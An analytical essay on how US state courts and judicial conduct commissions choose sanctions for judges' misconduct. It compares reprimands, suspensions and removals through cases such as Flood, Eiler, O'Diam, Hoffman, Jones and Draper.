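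Michigan treats misconduct on the bench as usually worse than private misconduct, because a judge who misuses power in court harms people who have no choice about being there. But some private conduct also shows that a person should not be judging others, so Washington's court requires a link between private misconduct and judicial duties. It found that link in the case of a judge who had committed domestic violence and had also made inappropriate statements while presiding over domestic violence cases.

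The link to judicial duties was much less specific in *Ruzumna*, where the court relied on the expectation that judges act with integrity. Almost any misconduct would meet that test. The court did not need such a broad test, since Ruzumna was on duty and had taken the stamp from the office of the judge he was replacing.

Good motives deserve the most credit when the misconduct was a single mistake, and little when the judge has made a practice of overriding the law. California's list distinguishes personal gain and vindictiveness from compassion and an interest in justice, and a judge who bends a rule out of pity is probably less corrupt than one who does it for money. But the other side in the case loses its impartial judge either way, and a judge who acts from conviction may be more likely to do it again. New York's highest court removed a judge who had improperly dismissed 16 cases, in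 disregard of the law, to achieve what it called "a personal sense of justice".

### Whether the lists limit anyone's discretion

An unweighted list of factors that can each count either way may justify almost any result. *Flood* supports this objection, because Washington's commission and supreme court applied the same factors, but the commission arrived at removal and the court at a 30-day suspension.

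*Ruzumna* shows how flexible the individual factors are. The court called the misuse of the stamps an isolated instance but still counted the "isolated or pattern" factor against Ruzumna, because he had earlier shown the parking attendant his name placard and his judicial robe. It also counted the misuse under several other headings, including the nature of the misconduct, the injury to others and the exploitation of office. One act can produce half a dozen aggravating factors, so the number of factors in such an opinion is a poor measure of seriousness. In *Muth*, by contrast, the court recorded that the judge had served for 13 years but did not indicate whether this helped him.

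The usual reply is that no formula could do better. California's supreme court said in *Furey* (1987) that choosing a sanction "is an art, not a science". Gray adds that most states have at most one or two formal cases a year, and misconduct ranges from taking a bribe to accepting an award at a charity dinner. Fixed weights drawn from so few and such varied cases would be arbitrary. Alaska's court uses a structured approach, but it also denies having a "magic formula" for balancing aggravating and mitigating factors.

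Alaska's method still leaves discretion in the first step. In *Dooley* the court made censure the presumptive sanction for negligent remarks that had damaged public confidence. The court cited a precedent in which negligence and significant harm had led to a public reprimand, but it did not explain why Dooley's sanction should have a different name. The method does make disagreements clearer, because whether a judge was negligent or knew what was happening is easier to argue about than whether ten factors add up to a censure.

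*Furey* is a good argument against a scoring system, but it does not excuse a commission from giving reasons. Michigan's supreme court enforces this duty by limiting its deference to the commission's recommendations, which it said in *Brennan* is "not a matter of blind faith". The commission must explain its findings and show a reasonable relationship between them and the sanction. It must also treat equivalent cases alike, which requires it to compare the judge's case with earlier ones. California's supreme court has refused to require such comparisons, on the ground that cases often differ too much for them to be useful.

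The shortage of precedents is also less of an obstacle in a large state. California's commission has imposed hundreds of sanctions, and the same problems come up repeatedly. Those cases could supply starting points for sanctioning poor demeanour or late decisions, though not rarer misconduct.

Some courts have managed this with far fewer cases. New Jersey's supreme court treats a public reprimand as the minimum for a judge convicted of drunk driving, and imposes a heavier sanction for a second conviction or for trying to use the office to escape the charge. In 1991, Mississippi's supreme court privately reprimanded the first judge who came before it for fixing tickets, and warned other judges that it would accept no excuse in future. It gave later offenders public reprimands and fines of $400 to $1,500.

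Gray recommended that commissions and courts develop baselines of this kind for common problems, using private cases with the names removed. One example was an informal resolution for a first finding of substantial delay in a single case, and a public reprimand for a second offence or for delay in several cases. Under that baseline, White's late ruling alone would have led to an informal response. To justify a public reprimand, the court would have needed to cite something more, such as the seven affidavits or the request she never read.

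## Reprimand, censure or suspension, and for how long

A commission or court that has decided on a public sanction must then decide whether to publish a rebuke alone or also fine or suspend the judge. A reprimand or censure leaves the judge's office, salary and caseload unchanged. An unpaid suspension takes away the judge's salary and work for a fixed period, during which people who come to that court have a different judge.

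### What each sanction does

Reprimands and censures work by letting anyone, including voters and people with a case in that court, read what the judge did. The two differ mainly in how strongly the panel condemns the conduct. Suspension is more severe, and in some states a different body has to impose it. Washington's commission can admonish, reprimand or censure a judge, but only the state supreme court can suspend one.

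New York does not allow suspension as a sanction, so a judge who is publicly disciplined there and stays in office receives either an admonition or a censure. In late 2026 the state's commission admonished a Brooklyn judge for "repeatedly invoking her judicial position" while contesting city citations for litter in front of her home, according to Law360's *NY Judge Admonished For Using Title To Fight Garbage Fines*. An admonition, the mildest public sanction, seems right for misusing her title over a household fine.

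The commission chose the same sanction for a misuse that was more worrying because someone's liberty was at stake. *Ontario County judge agrees to admonition over improper bail request* (2026) recounts that Kristina Karle, a judge in Ontario County, repeatedly mentioned her judicial office in January 2025 while trying to get another judge to hold the daughter of her sister's friend on bail. Moule (2026), in *State judicial commission admonishes Ontario County Judge Karle*, describes admonishment as New York's second-lowest penalty, above only a confidential letter.

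Karle's agreement to the admonition may have helped her. Law & Crime's *Judge called out for angrily invoking her office* reports that the commission admonished Judge Jill Epstein in 2023 for cursing at a double-parked teacher and invoking her office, and that its administrator explained that Epstein had accepted responsibility.

But a judge who agrees to a sanction can still receive more than an admonition. In October 2026 the commission censured Jeffrey Gershuny, a Manhattan judge who had no disciplinary record, apologised and consented to the sanction. Max (2026) reported in *A NYC judge brought his gun into court for an 'experiment'* that a police officer was testifying about a search in which he had found a gun in a bag. Gershuny held up a bag and told the officer that it contained the judge's own gun, to test whether the officer could tell. The bag held a stapler, and the gun was on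 the courtroom floor by the judge's foot. The commission's administrator stressed that Gershuny had tried to trick a witness about important evidence. Gershuny had also left the gun unsecured.

Fines usually accompany some other sanction. Gray, in *11 Judges Removed in 2005*, counted 13 unpaid suspensions that year, lasting from three and a half days to four years, and fines of $500 to $50,000. Five of the fines came with a suspension and four with a reprimand, and none was imposed alone. In July 2025, Florida's supreme court suspended, fined and reprimanded a judge who had asked a lawyer, from the bench, why he had not returned her call about joining her re-election committee. She had also made prohibited political contributions and had been disciplined before.

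The length of a suspension and the size of a fine can rarely be based on amounts in the misconduct itself, but they could in the shortest suspension of 2005. A New Mexico magistrate had worked 24 hours for a tribal court while the state was also paying him. The state supreme court suspended him for 3.5 days, fined him the $840 he had earned from the tribal court and reprimanded him. In Massachusetts the same year, a judge received a one-year suspension and a $50,000 fine for inappropriate conduct towards two female court employees. That kind of misconduct can't be converted into months or dollars, so courts have to look at what other judges received.

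### Conditions and stayed suspensions

A court can attach conditions to a public sanction and defer all or part of a suspension as long as the judge meets them. In 2005 Louisiana's supreme court gave a justice of the peace a one-year suspension for missing compulsory training, but deferred the whole year as long as he complied with the training rules from then on. New Mexico's supreme court gave a judge an eight-week suspension for interfering in a matter that involved her son. It deferred six of those weeks on condition that she complete a year of supervised probation.

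A judge who complies with a fully deferred suspension loses no pay and no time on the bench. The suspension differs from a reprimand because the court has already set the next sanction, and the judge knows what it is.

The Supreme Court of Ohio's *Disciplinary Counsel v. O'Diam* (2022) shows how courts decide whether a judge must serve a suspension. Thomas O'Diam, a probate judge, allowed his daughter to practise in his court if the parties signed waivers. Grant Buccalo, who had signed one in his mother's estate case, later spoke for about two and a half minutes at a county commissioners' meeting and said that O'Diam should not hear his own relatives' cases. O'Diam ordered him to attend a "status conference" under threat of contempt, without telling him what it was about. There he put Buccalo under oath, questioned him about the remarks for nearly an hour, and then let his daughter question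 him for another 15 minutes. A week later O'Diam went to the commissioners himself and called Buccalo's conduct despicable.

O'Diam and the disciplinary counsel both asked for a public reprimand. The hearing panel recommended a six-month suspension, stayed in full. The disciplinary board wanted him to serve the six months, off the bench and without pay. The court followed the panel by five votes to two. O'Diam had to commit no further misconduct and take six hours of classes on demeanour and civility, or he would serve the full term.

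The court relied on three earlier cases, all with six-month suspensions. It had stayed the suspensions of two judges, one who summoned a car's owner and driver to his courtroom to berate them about driving he had witnessed, and another who swore at a defendant and meddled in a police inquiry. But it had made a magistrate, Bachman, serve his suspension because he had jailed a woman for screaming in the hallway and she had spent two days in custody. The court considered O'Diam's misconduct less serious than Bachman's, largely because nobody had gone to jail in O'Diam's case.

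That distinction is easy to apply, but it favours the judge who was arguably more to blame. Bachman reacted in the heat of the moment, while O'Diam prepared exhibits and questions and was still attacking Buccalo a week later. The panel also found that O'Diam did not fully accept responsibility. If the aim is to deter judges from planning misconduct like this, the board and the two dissenting justices had the better argument.

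### *In re Flood*

Tracy Flood took the bench in January 2022 as the only judge of the municipal court in Bremerton, Washington. She was the city's first female judge and its first Black judge. Relations with her staff soon broke down. Employees testified that she criticised them unfairly and belittled them, and some described crying, anxiety and lost sleep. Nineteen employees left during her tenure, including some she had hired as replacements.

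Before the commission's public hearing, Flood admitted in a signed stipulation that she had broken three rules, which require a judge to comply with the law and the conduct code, to promote public confidence in the courts, and to be patient, dignified and courteous. After the hearing, the commission found that she had also failed to run the court competently and diligently. At one point the court was holding about $40,000 in restitution that defendants had paid for victims. One defendant sat in jail for 30 days because a hospital had never received the court's order to begin treatment. Police arrested someone on a warrant that the court had cancelled without telling them.

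The commission censured Flood and recommended removal. It doubted she would accept coaching, cited the damage to the court's work and faulted her cooperation with the proceedings. The state supreme court reviewed the evidence for itself and unanimously refused to remove her, because she had not flagrantly and intentionally violated her oath or misused her power.

Chief Justice Stephens, who wrote for the court, was also more hopeful about Flood than the commission had been. Flood had asked court managers for help, but nobody had given her an experienced judge as a mentor. One of the commission's main witnesses agreed that a mentor would help her. The court also found that some staff and lawyers had shown racial and gender bias towards her, so it would not blame her for every staff departure and everything that followed.

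Having ruled out removal, the court set the length of a suspension by placing Flood between two earlier Washington judges.

| Judge | Conduct | Time on the bench | Unpaid suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judith Eiler (2010) | Insulted people who appeared without lawyers, after an earlier reprimand for the same thing | Almost 20 years | 5 days |
| Tracy Flood (2025) | Harsh to staff and lawyers; did not fix serious problems in running the court | Less than 4 years | 30 days |
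| Judge Tollefson (2000) | Angry language to staff and other judges; made orders without notice to the parties; investigated cases himself | Close to 20 years | 5 months |

Flood had done more harm to her staff than Eiler had done to litigants, so the court wanted a longer suspension than Eiler's five days. It wanted a shorter one than Tollefson's five months because Flood was inexperienced and had not disregarded her duties intentionally. The court concluded that these comparisons could support a suspension of 60 to 90 days. It did not explain how it reached those figures, but the range includes the midpoint between the two earlier suspensions, about 78 days.

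The lower end of that scale depended on one vote. The commission had recommended a 90-day suspension for Eiler, and the justices split three ways, as Justice James Johnson (2010) describes in *In re the Disciplinary Proceeding Against Eiler*. Four voted for five days and four, including Stephens, for 90. The ninth, Justice Sanders, thought a reprimand was enough and voted for five days only to prevent the longer suspension. If one more justice had voted for 90 days, the same reasoning would have put Flood's suspension above 90 days.

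Decisions from other states would not have settled the length of the suspension either. Most judges disciplined for rudeness alone have received a reprimand or censure, but courts have suspended judges over abusive demeanour for 15 days in Missouri, 60 days in Louisiana and six months in Michigan. Sanctions have continued to vary since *Flood*. New York's commission decided in February 2026 to censure Susan Kesick, a town justice whose term runs to the end of 2029, according to Radio Catskill's *Ulster County Town Justice Censured for Hostile Work Environment* (2026). In November 2026, Texas gave a public warning to Nathan Milliron, a Houston judge whose tirade at a computer technician had gone viral, as reported in Legal Newsline's *Texas warns judge who went viral for berating IT tech* (2026).

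The Washington court then cut Flood's suspension to 30 days, from 60 to 90. Under the state constitution, a judge is suspended with pay as soon as the commission recommends removal, and Flood had been on this interim suspension since January 31, 2025. The filing period for re-election passed during that time, and she did not run. Her unpaid suspension began on December 4 and her term ended on December 31, so she lost about four weeks' pay. Before she can seek another judicial post, she must complete a mentoring or coaching programme that the chief justice approves.

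Justice Charles Johnson agreed that removal was unjustified but dissented from the suspension. He thought Flood should not have spent almost a year off the bench because of a mistaken recommendation. That could not be undone, but he would have imposed no further suspension.

### Whether a court can presume that judges obey

The court's optimism about Flood depended partly on a general premise of judicial discipline, that judges will heed court orders. Otherwise, Stephens wrote, every sanction short of removal would be meaningless.

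Eiler's history does little to support that premise. In 2005 she stipulated that she had mistreated people who appeared before her without lawyers. The commission reprimanded her and required her to take ethics training, reread the conduct code and complete behavioural therapy, all of which she had done by August 2006. By February 2008 the commission's counsel had gathered ten new cases, and five more followed after she learned of the allegations. She had called drivers idiots, interrupted a teenager and his father as they tried to explain a missed hearing, and whistled at people to get their attention.

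Eiler later testified that she had signed the first stipulation only to end that case and did not believe the rules governed her behaviour in the courtroom. Her testimony weakens one reason for confidence in Flood, whose stipulation the court treated as a sign that she was open to improvement. A judge facing a public hearing has other reasons to sign a stipulation.

Other judges have also returned to misconduct after being sanctioned. Jacqueline McVay, an Arizona justice of the peace, was censured for lateness in 2005 and became more punctual for a time, but by 2006 she was arriving late more often. In May 2026 California's commission publicly admonished Thomas Griego, who had mistreated people without lawyers in small claims hearings and left the commission's letters unanswered for months. This was not his first admonishment, according to the headline of Daily Journal's *LA judge admonished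 again for misconduct* (2026). These cases show that sanctions sometimes fail, but not how often, because a judge who improves after a reprimand gives a court no reason to write a second opinion.

The premise is also too strong. Even if a judge ignores a reprimand, voters learn about the misconduct and other judges learn where the limits are. Gray notes that Alaska's supreme court has counted informing the public as one of the ways discipline protects it. The premise doesn't explain why Flood needed a 30-day suspension either. If judges obey court orders, she would presumably have obeyed a censure that required mentoring. The suspension makes more sense as a measure of how serious her conduct was compared with that of other judges.

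Presuming that a judge will obey is still a sensible starting point if the judge has not yet had a chance to, but the presumption should weaken once a sanction has failed. The lead opinion in *Eiler* followed this approach. It acknowledged that similar conduct usually led to a reprimand or censure, but chose suspension because a reprimand had not worked, and warned that removal might come next.

Given that reasoning, a five-day suspension was too cautious. Justice Alexander, writing for the four dissenters, objected that it was only slightly more severe than the sanction that had already failed. Johnson had counted it in Eiler's favour that the proven incidents made up well under one per cent of her caseload. But one clerk in her court testified that she behaved this way "pretty much all the time", and another said she did so half the time or more.

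### Whether a judge's finances count

An unpaid suspension can cost one judge far more than another. McVay took office on January 1, 1989, and would complete 20 years, enough for a full pension, when her term ended in December 2008. After her lateness returned and staff complained about how she treated them, the hearing panel considered a two-month suspension. Her lawyer explained that she would lose far more from her pension than two months' pay.

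The panel accepted a deal instead. McVay would pay a fine of $6,300, spend two months on other court duties, take management courses and retire at the end of her term. The commission mistakenly believed that the fine equalled two months of her salary.

In *In re McVay* (2007), Arizona's supreme court rejected the agreement on sanctions. It held that discipline exists to protect the public and the integrity of the courts, and that a suspension's effect on a judge's pension is irrelevant to those purposes. The court reasoned that many judges could avoid the sanction they deserved if such effects counted. Because McVay had admitted the facts only on condition that she received the agreed sanctions, the court could not simply suspend her, so it sent the case back.

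Without the rule, a judge close to a valuable pension could be harder to suspend than a new one, which would be obviously unfair. But under the rule, the same suspension for the same misconduct may affect two judges very differently. That matters less if the sanction is chosen only for what the public needs.

But the public may have needed less than the court assumed. Under the agreement, McVay would have spent two months away from her usual duties and then left the bench for good within about two years. The strongest objection to the deal was that the panel had openly preferred it for the sake of her pension.

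*Flood* is hard to reconcile with Arizona's approach. The Washington court reduced the judge's suspension partly because the interim suspension had already affected her in non-financial ways, including the experience of being publicly suspended while facing permanent removal. The court also considered the effect on the people of Bremerton, which Arizona's court would presumably allow.

### Whether suspensions can run one after another

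West Virginia's supreme court cannot remove a judge. Its harshest sanction is a one-year suspension without pay and a $5,000 fine. In December 2005 it had to sanction a magistrate named Toler, who had subjected four women to sexual contact on four occasions while he was on duty. The women had come to the magistrate court for help, some because of domestic violence.

The court held for the first time that suspensions could run consecutively, and gave Toler four one-year suspensions in a row, four $5,000 fines and a censure. Otherwise, it reasoned, a judge who committed 50 separate acts of misconduct would face the same maximum as a judge who committed one. It added that each woman's complaint could have been a separate case with its own sanction.

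This reasoning is persuasive on Toler's facts. But a four-year suspension is as long as a West Virginia magistrate's elected term, so the court came close to removing a magistrate, which it had no power to do. The same reasoning could also produce absurd totals. A year for each of the 15 documented incidents in Eiler's second case would have meant a 15-year suspension for rudeness. Toler's four acts were different because each was serious enough to justify the maximum by itself.

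The problem of what to count comes up even where suspensions do not run consecutively. Sanders thought Eiler's second sanction should be no heavier than her first because the first case had involved five rules and the second only one. O'Diam argued that he could not have shown a pattern because he had broken a single rule. Both arguments depend on how the authorities labelled the conduct. Ohio's court looked instead at what O'Diam had done and found three separate failures under the one rule: questioning Buccalo himself, not restraining his daughter, and speaking to the commissioners.

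### Interim suspension before judgment

In Washington and New York, a judge on interim suspension is still paid. New York's highest court, for example, suspended Judge Blackburne with pay while it reviewed the commission's decision to remove her. She had ordered a court officer to take a defendant out by a back stairway so he could avoid a detective waiting to arrest him. Two commission members dissented, arguing that censure was enough. The court removed her in 2006.

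A judge suspended while a court considers removal loses months on the bench even if the court decides against it. Flood spent about ten months on paid suspension. The majority said that a paid suspension is "not properly regarded" as a sanction, but it still took 30 to 60 days off her unpaid suspension because of it. It also thought that such a long absence would show judges and the public how serious the misconduct had been, which is what a sanction is meant to do.

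The majority's position is hard to defend on its own terms. If the ten months of paid leave were only a precaution, they were no reason to shorten the suspension. If they counted as a sanction, they already exceeded the court's 90-day maximum more than three times over. Johnson's dissent is more consistent. The best argument against it is that a judge on paid leave loses no salary. Under his approach, Flood would have received full pay until her term ended, despite proven harm to her staff and to people with cases in her court.

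Washington's rule also gives its commission more power than the constitution's drafters seem to have intended. Only the supreme court can suspend a judge as a sanction, but the commission can keep a judge off the bench for months by recommending removal, even if every justice later rejects the recommendation. The rule did not affect Eiler, because the commission had rejected its own counsel's request to seek her removal. She had, however, taken a month's leave in 2004 at the request of her presiding judges, who had received complaints about her. The leave was about six times as long as the suspension she eventually served.

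Requiring evidence of danger to the public before any interim suspension would avoid much of this problem. Someone would then have had to decide whether Bremerton needed protection from Flood while the case was pending. The jailed defendant and the false arrest were evidence that it did, but a court might have dealt with the danger by putting another judge in charge of administration and letting Flood continue to hear cases.

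## Deciding whether to remove a judge

Courts treat removal as a last resort because a removed judge, unlike a suspended one, usually does not return to the bench. Missouri's supreme court wrote in 1993 that judges need not "fear removal after every misstep", because nobody is perfect. No court disagrees, but this principle is no help in deciding whether a judge deserves a long suspension or has to leave, and the tests courts use to decide that differ from state to state.

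### The tests for removal

New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, reserves removal for "truly egregious" conduct, and even extremely poor judgment is not enough. Gray quotes this standard from *Matter of Mazzei* (1993). The court followed it again in *Matter of Skinner* (1997), where it also exercised its own judgment about the penalty.

The standard is hard to apply because nearly all misconduct involves poor judgment. In 2023 the court found that a town justice's behaviour "transcends poor judgment" and removed him. He had signed a statement admitting that he brandished a loaded gun at a litigant waiting for his case, according to Public Personnel Law's *State Commission on Judicial Conduct determined a Town Court justice should be* (2023). He had also raised funds improperly. Jeffrey Gershuny, the Manhattan judge who left his gun on the courtroom floor but didn't threaten anyone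 with it, received only a censure.

When deciding whether to remove a judge, Washington's supreme court looks for a flagrant and intentional violation of the judge's oath, or a misuse of power. This test gives less weight to harm than to the judge's intent and how the judge used the office. Judge Tracy Flood kept her position, although her court's disorganisation had seriously hurt people, because she had not meant to neglect her duties.

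New Jersey removes judges for misconduct that is "flagrant and severe". The state's conduct committee can find a violation on clear and convincing evidence, but the state supreme court can order removal only on proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The higher standard makes sense for a sanction that ends a career, though it doesn't define which misconduct is severe enough.

Pennsylvania's supreme court has a smaller role than Washington's because a separate Court of Judicial Discipline chooses the sanction. In *In re Roca* (2017), the justices upheld the removal of Angeles Roca, a Philadelphia judge who had sought another judge's help with her son's tax case. They considered whether removal was wholly out of proportion to what she had done. Under that test, the justices can uphold a sanction harsher than the one they would have chosen. Washington's justices decide the sanction themselves, so they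 could reject the commission's recommendation to remove Flood.

### Gray's study of 110 removals

From 1990 through 2001, states removed 110 judges or former judges through disciplinary proceedings, by Gray's count. New York removed the most, with 41, followed by Florida with eight, Mississippi with seven, Pennsylvania with six and California with five. Twenty-four states removed none, but five of those had no power to remove a judge through discipline.

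The count leaves out many judges who might have been removed. Between 1990 and 1999, about 625 judges resigned, retired, lost re-election, did not run again, or died while a complaint was pending. Gray considers it impossible to say how many of them would have been removed.

New York's large share of removals has several likely causes. The state has well over a thousand town and village justices, many of them part-time and without law degrees. Some of its removals came from problems typical of small, one-person courts, such as failing to pass court funds on to the state. New York's commission can also continue a removal case for 120 days after a judge resigns, so resigning does not always prevent removal.

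New York's lack of suspension as a sanction may also affect the number of removals. It could raise the number, because a judge who deserves more than censure can only be removed. It could also lower it, because a panel that finds removal too harsh has to fall back on censure. Gray's totals cannot show which effect is larger.

Removal makes up a much larger share of judicial sanctions in New York than in California. Since 1978, New York's commission has decided on removal 187 times, censure 361 times and admonition 292 times, according to The Evening Sun's *NY Judicial Commission* (2026). Removals are about 22% of that total. In California, they were 6% of public sanctions from 2016 through 2025. Part of the gap may be due to California judges who resigned before the commission could remove them.

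Gray identifies several factors that recur in removal cases, including dishonesty, a pattern of misconduct, earlier discipline and the judge's response to the investigation. These factors often appear together, as they did in *Inquiry Concerning Hyde*. In that case, the California Commission on Judicial Performance found seven incidents of misconduct by an Alameda County judge whom it had already disciplined five times. The new misconduct closely resembled the old, and the judge had not been candid in his filings. Because the earlier discipline had not stopped the misconduct, the commission had little reason to expect that another sanction short of removal would work.

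The judge's response to the investigation was central in the case of Jordon Lilley, a town justice in Smithville, New York. In April 2026 the state's commission decided that he should be removed from office. It found that he had privately advised landlords on how to evict tenants without going to court, and the tenants lost their homes unfairly. He had also issued an unlawful order of protection, obstructed the investigation and destroyed emails. The Evening Sun's report puts the obstruction first. The evictions did more harm to ordinary people, but destroying evidence makes it harder for a commission to find out how much harm a judge has done.

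### When a small lie costs a judge the office

Earlier discipline and a pattern of misconduct suggest that milder sanctions will not work. Dishonesty can justify removal even for a first offence, and even if very little was at stake.

David Ruzumna, the temporary judge who misused a colleague's signature stamp to get $10 off his parking, later lied about it. Washington's supreme court removed him in April 2026. His misconduct did far less harm than Flood's, since her court's failures had left a defendant in jail for 30 days. But Flood was overwhelmed, while Ruzumna deliberately used the symbols of judicial authority for his own benefit.

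The stamp also mattered much more than the discount. Jailers, clerks and police officers act on stamped court documents without calling the judge to check, which is safe only if judges never use the stamp for private purposes.

Lying about misconduct is a separate reason to consider removal. In *Inquiry Concerning Saucedo* (2015), the California Commission on Judicial Performance called honesty "a minimum qualification" for every judge and said that few actions justify removal more than deliberately giving it false information. Judges decide whether witnesses are telling the truth, and a judge who lies under oath has broken a rule that witnesses in the judge's own court must follow. Commissions also depend on judges' answers, and if lying carried no extra risk, any judge with something to hide would have a reason to lie.

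Ruzumna's false explanation of his use of the stamp is better evidence about his fitness to judge than the original note is. When he gave that explanation, he was answering for official misconduct and his position was at stake. A lie over $10 is weaker evidence that someone will lie over anything, because many people are careless with the truth about parking and would never falsify a court order.

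If a commission treats every account it disbelieves as a lie, a judge who denies a charge and loses can face removal for the denial. Objective evidence reduces this risk. California's commission removed Judge Patrick Couwenberg for false statements about his education and military service, which investigators could check against records. He had made some of these statements to become a judge and repeated others to the commission while it was investigating him.

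In the California Commission on Judicial Performance's *In re Inquiry Concerning Ross*, the evidence of dishonesty depended more on witnesses' credibility. The special masters repeatedly disbelieved Judge Ross's testimony, and the commission agreed after hearing from him itself. It concluded that he was "fundamentally unsuited to be a judge". A second hearing gives some protection against error, but commissions should be more cautious when the main evidence of a lie is that the judge seemed unconvincing.

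### New Jersey's new rule on sexual misconduct

Courts can also decide that they have been too lenient. In October 2022, a 27-year-old court clerk visited the beach house of her superior, R. Douglas Hoffman, a 75-year-old part-time municipal judge who had invited his staff to drop in. They drank beer and whiskey for several hours, and she told him about sexual problems with her boyfriend. Hoffman touched her knee, which she took as comfort, but by her account he then slid his hand up her leg to her crotch. Hoffman admitted patting her knee and thigh but denied that this was sexual, and at his hearing he asked, "Why do I need permission for that?"

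The clerk left the house immediately and told her supervisor the same day. She later quit her job to avoid him, and a year after the incident she still had nightmares.

The New Jersey Supreme Court unanimously removed Judge R. Douglas Hoffman in 2025 (*In the Matter of R. Douglas Hoffman*). Hoffman had argued that a suspension would be consistent with earlier cases, and the older of those cases supported him.

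| Year | Judge | Misconduct | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Seaman | Harassed a law clerk over a long period, including reaching under her skirt | 60-day suspension |
| 2006 | Subryan | Forcibly kissed a law clerk | Two-month suspension |
| 2012 | Jones | Groped probation officers and tried to kiss several women | Four-month suspension |
| 2020 | Russo | Questioned an alleged sexual assault victim inappropriately, among other misconduct | Removal |
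| 2022 | Falcone, a former part-time judge | Touched a client's employee sexually and testified dishonestly | Censure and permanent bar |
| 2025 | Hoffman | Touched a court clerk sexually without consent | Removal and permanent bar |

The court noted that the suspensions were at least a decade old and that judges now receive training on sexual harassment. It did not try to show that Hoffman had behaved worse than Seaman. From now on, it said, egregious sexual misconduct "will result in removal from office and not a period of suspension".

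The court was right to abandon the old sanctions. If a judge with a long history of harassment returns after 60 days, the employee who complained has to work near the judge again or leave, and colleagues learn that complaining achieves little. The state's attorney general also argued that lenient precedents had failed to deter misconduct.

It is less clear that Hoffman should have been the first judge to face the stricter rule. Mississippi's supreme court had warned judges before it became stricter about ticket-fixing. New Jersey's court could similarly have suspended Hoffman and announced that it would remove judges in future cases. Instead, it relied on *Russo* and *Falcone* as signs that sanctions were already getting heavier. Hoffman answered that Russo's case involved misconduct on the bench and Falcone's involved a crime.

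Hoffman could reasonably complain that he had no notice of the penalty, but no judge needs a precedent to know that touching a drunk employee sexually is wrong. Since discipline is supposed to protect the public and the courts, the more important question was whether court employees should have to work under him. He had a long career and no record of discipline, but he expressed no remorse, and the committee found him flippant at his hearing.

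The court did not define "egregious". The new rule would presumably cover a forced kiss like the one in 2006, but probably not a single crude remark. Courts will have to decide in later cases whether it covers conduct of intermediate severity.

### Walter Jones

On October 27, 2026, New York's Court of Appeals removed Walter Jones, a lawyer who had been a town justice in Canandaigua since 1999. The case concerned two incidents five days apart in May 2024 (*Canandaigua town justice removed after racial slur and biased comments*, 2026).

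In a conversation outside the county jail, Jones used the n-word at least three times in front of a court employee and an assistant public defender. He said he was quoting his father in a story about tolerance and that a euphemism would have spoiled it. The referee who heard the evidence rejected his claims that he had said the word only once, that he had warned his listeners, and that he would have told the story the same way to a Black person.

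The second incident took place in court, where a Black woman with visible facial injuries told Jones that she needed to return to the hospital. He refused to release her without bail, and she accused him and the county of racism. After she left the room, Jones said from the bench, "Naturally she played the race card." He told her lawyer that she would probably have attacked the lawyer if she had not been in handcuffs. Jones later said he made the "race card" remark because he felt bad for her, but the commission did not believe him.

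If Jones had told the story only outside the jail, his conduct could be called extremely poor judgment, which is not enough for removal in New York. His remarks in court are harder to excuse. He had just used his power to keep the woman in custody, and he dismissed her complaint of bias in front of her lawyer. Any Black defendant who heard about this would have reason to doubt that Jones would be fair. The court found at least an appearance of racial bias and rejected his argument that people disagree about whether such remarks are improper.

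Jones had also received cautions in 2021 and in March 2024, according to *Canandaigua town judge suspended as appeals court reviews removal recommendation* (2026). The second came only two months before the incidents. Finger Lakes Daily News' *Canandaigua Judge Suspended as Court Reviews Removal Decision* reports that the commission thought he had "irreparably damaged" public confidence. "Irreparably" is a strong word for the effect of two conversations. The recent caution and the accounts the referee disbelieved are better reasons to think a censure would have failed.

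In April 2026, the New York Court of Appeals suspended Jones with pay during its review (*Matter of Jones v New York State Commn. on Jud. Conduct*, 2026). A censure would have ended that suspension and returned him to the same courtroom. The court could not consider a long unpaid suspension, which is an option in many other states.

### Robert Draper

California's commission faced a similar choice on November 10, 2026, since it also cannot suspend a judge as a sanction. It removed Robert Draper, an 84-year-old Los Angeles judge. His 14-year record had been unblemished, according to Hernández (2026) in *Embroiled LA County judge is removed from the bench for 'severe misconduct'*.

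The best-known charge came from a hearing in February 2023, after the trial of a sexual harassment case. *Judge removed for engaging in 'extensive and severe misconduct'* (Robert, 2026) describes how Draper lectured a Black lawyer about Black football players and race relations in the South. In his chambers, he told women working on the case about male lawyers at his old firm who had slept with their secretaries. An appeals court later reversed the $10 million verdict in the case because of his racial comments, according to Law360's *LA Judge Ousted After 'Extreme' Remarks Upend $10M Verdict*.

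Draper was also charged with making inappropriate comments to a female colleague, having improper private communications about cases and disclosing confidential juvenile records. He answered that the credible evidence contradicted the charges or that they lacked context, Robert reports. *涉性騷擾及種族歧視 洛縣84歲法官被革職* (2026), in the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報, reports 17 findings of misconduct against Draper and his plan to ask the state supreme court to review the decision.

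A clean record usually favours a milder sanction, and California often starts with a private one. The California Commission on Judicial Performance's *Public Decisions Database* gives the commission's reasons for going straight to removal with Judge Draper. The commission found that he had committed extensive and severe misconduct, failed to cooperate with the investigation, lacked insight and remorse, and was not candid when he testified. The number and variety of charges made it difficult to see the misconduct as a lapse. Without the last three findings, though, a censure would have been easier to defend for a judge who had never been warned.

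### Whether election should protect a judge

Jones and Draper both held seats that voters fill. Courts in Arizona, Louisiana and Washington have acknowledged that removal overrides the public's choice and should therefore be rare.

In Canandaigua, Jones's term ran until the end of 2027, but *Canandaigua seeks town justice applicants by Nov. 13* (2026) explains that it was too late to fill the vacancy by election. *Canandaigua appoints Catherine Menikotz as interim town justice* (2026) reports that the town board interviewed six candidates and chose Catherine Menikotz. She will hold the elected seat by appointment for just over a year from December 15.

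Courts have several answers to judges who argue against removal because voters elected them. In 1998, a Texas review court said that voters limited their own choice when they approved a constitution with a removal process. This is a good argument that courts may remove elected judges, but it does not help a court decide how serious misconduct must be to justify removal.

Voters may also know too little about a judge's misconduct when they re-elect her. In *Doan* (1995), California's supreme court gave little weight to a judge's re-election because voters had only "limited knowledge of her improprieties". The formal proceedings had stayed confidential until after the vote. Indiana's supreme court reasoned similarly in 1992 about a judge who was re-elected when the fact-finding had barely begun.

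This answer is weaker when the charges are public. California's commission published its case against Draper in January 2026, and special masters held a six-day hearing shortly before the June primary, as LAist reported. Voters then denied him another term, which *Embattled LA County judge loses seat in primary election* (Hernández, 2026) called a rare step. The election worked in that case, but slowly. By then, Draper had not heard a case for about three years.

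Informed voters might also choose to keep a judge who should not be on the bench. Florida's supreme court said in 1993 that a judge who commits a grievous wrong that should destroy public confidence must go, even if the public's confidence survives. This is the most convincing of the courts' answers, because the people a judge mistreats may be a small or unpopular minority of the voters. The woman in Jones's courtroom was entitled to an impartial judge whether or not most of Canandaigua liked him.

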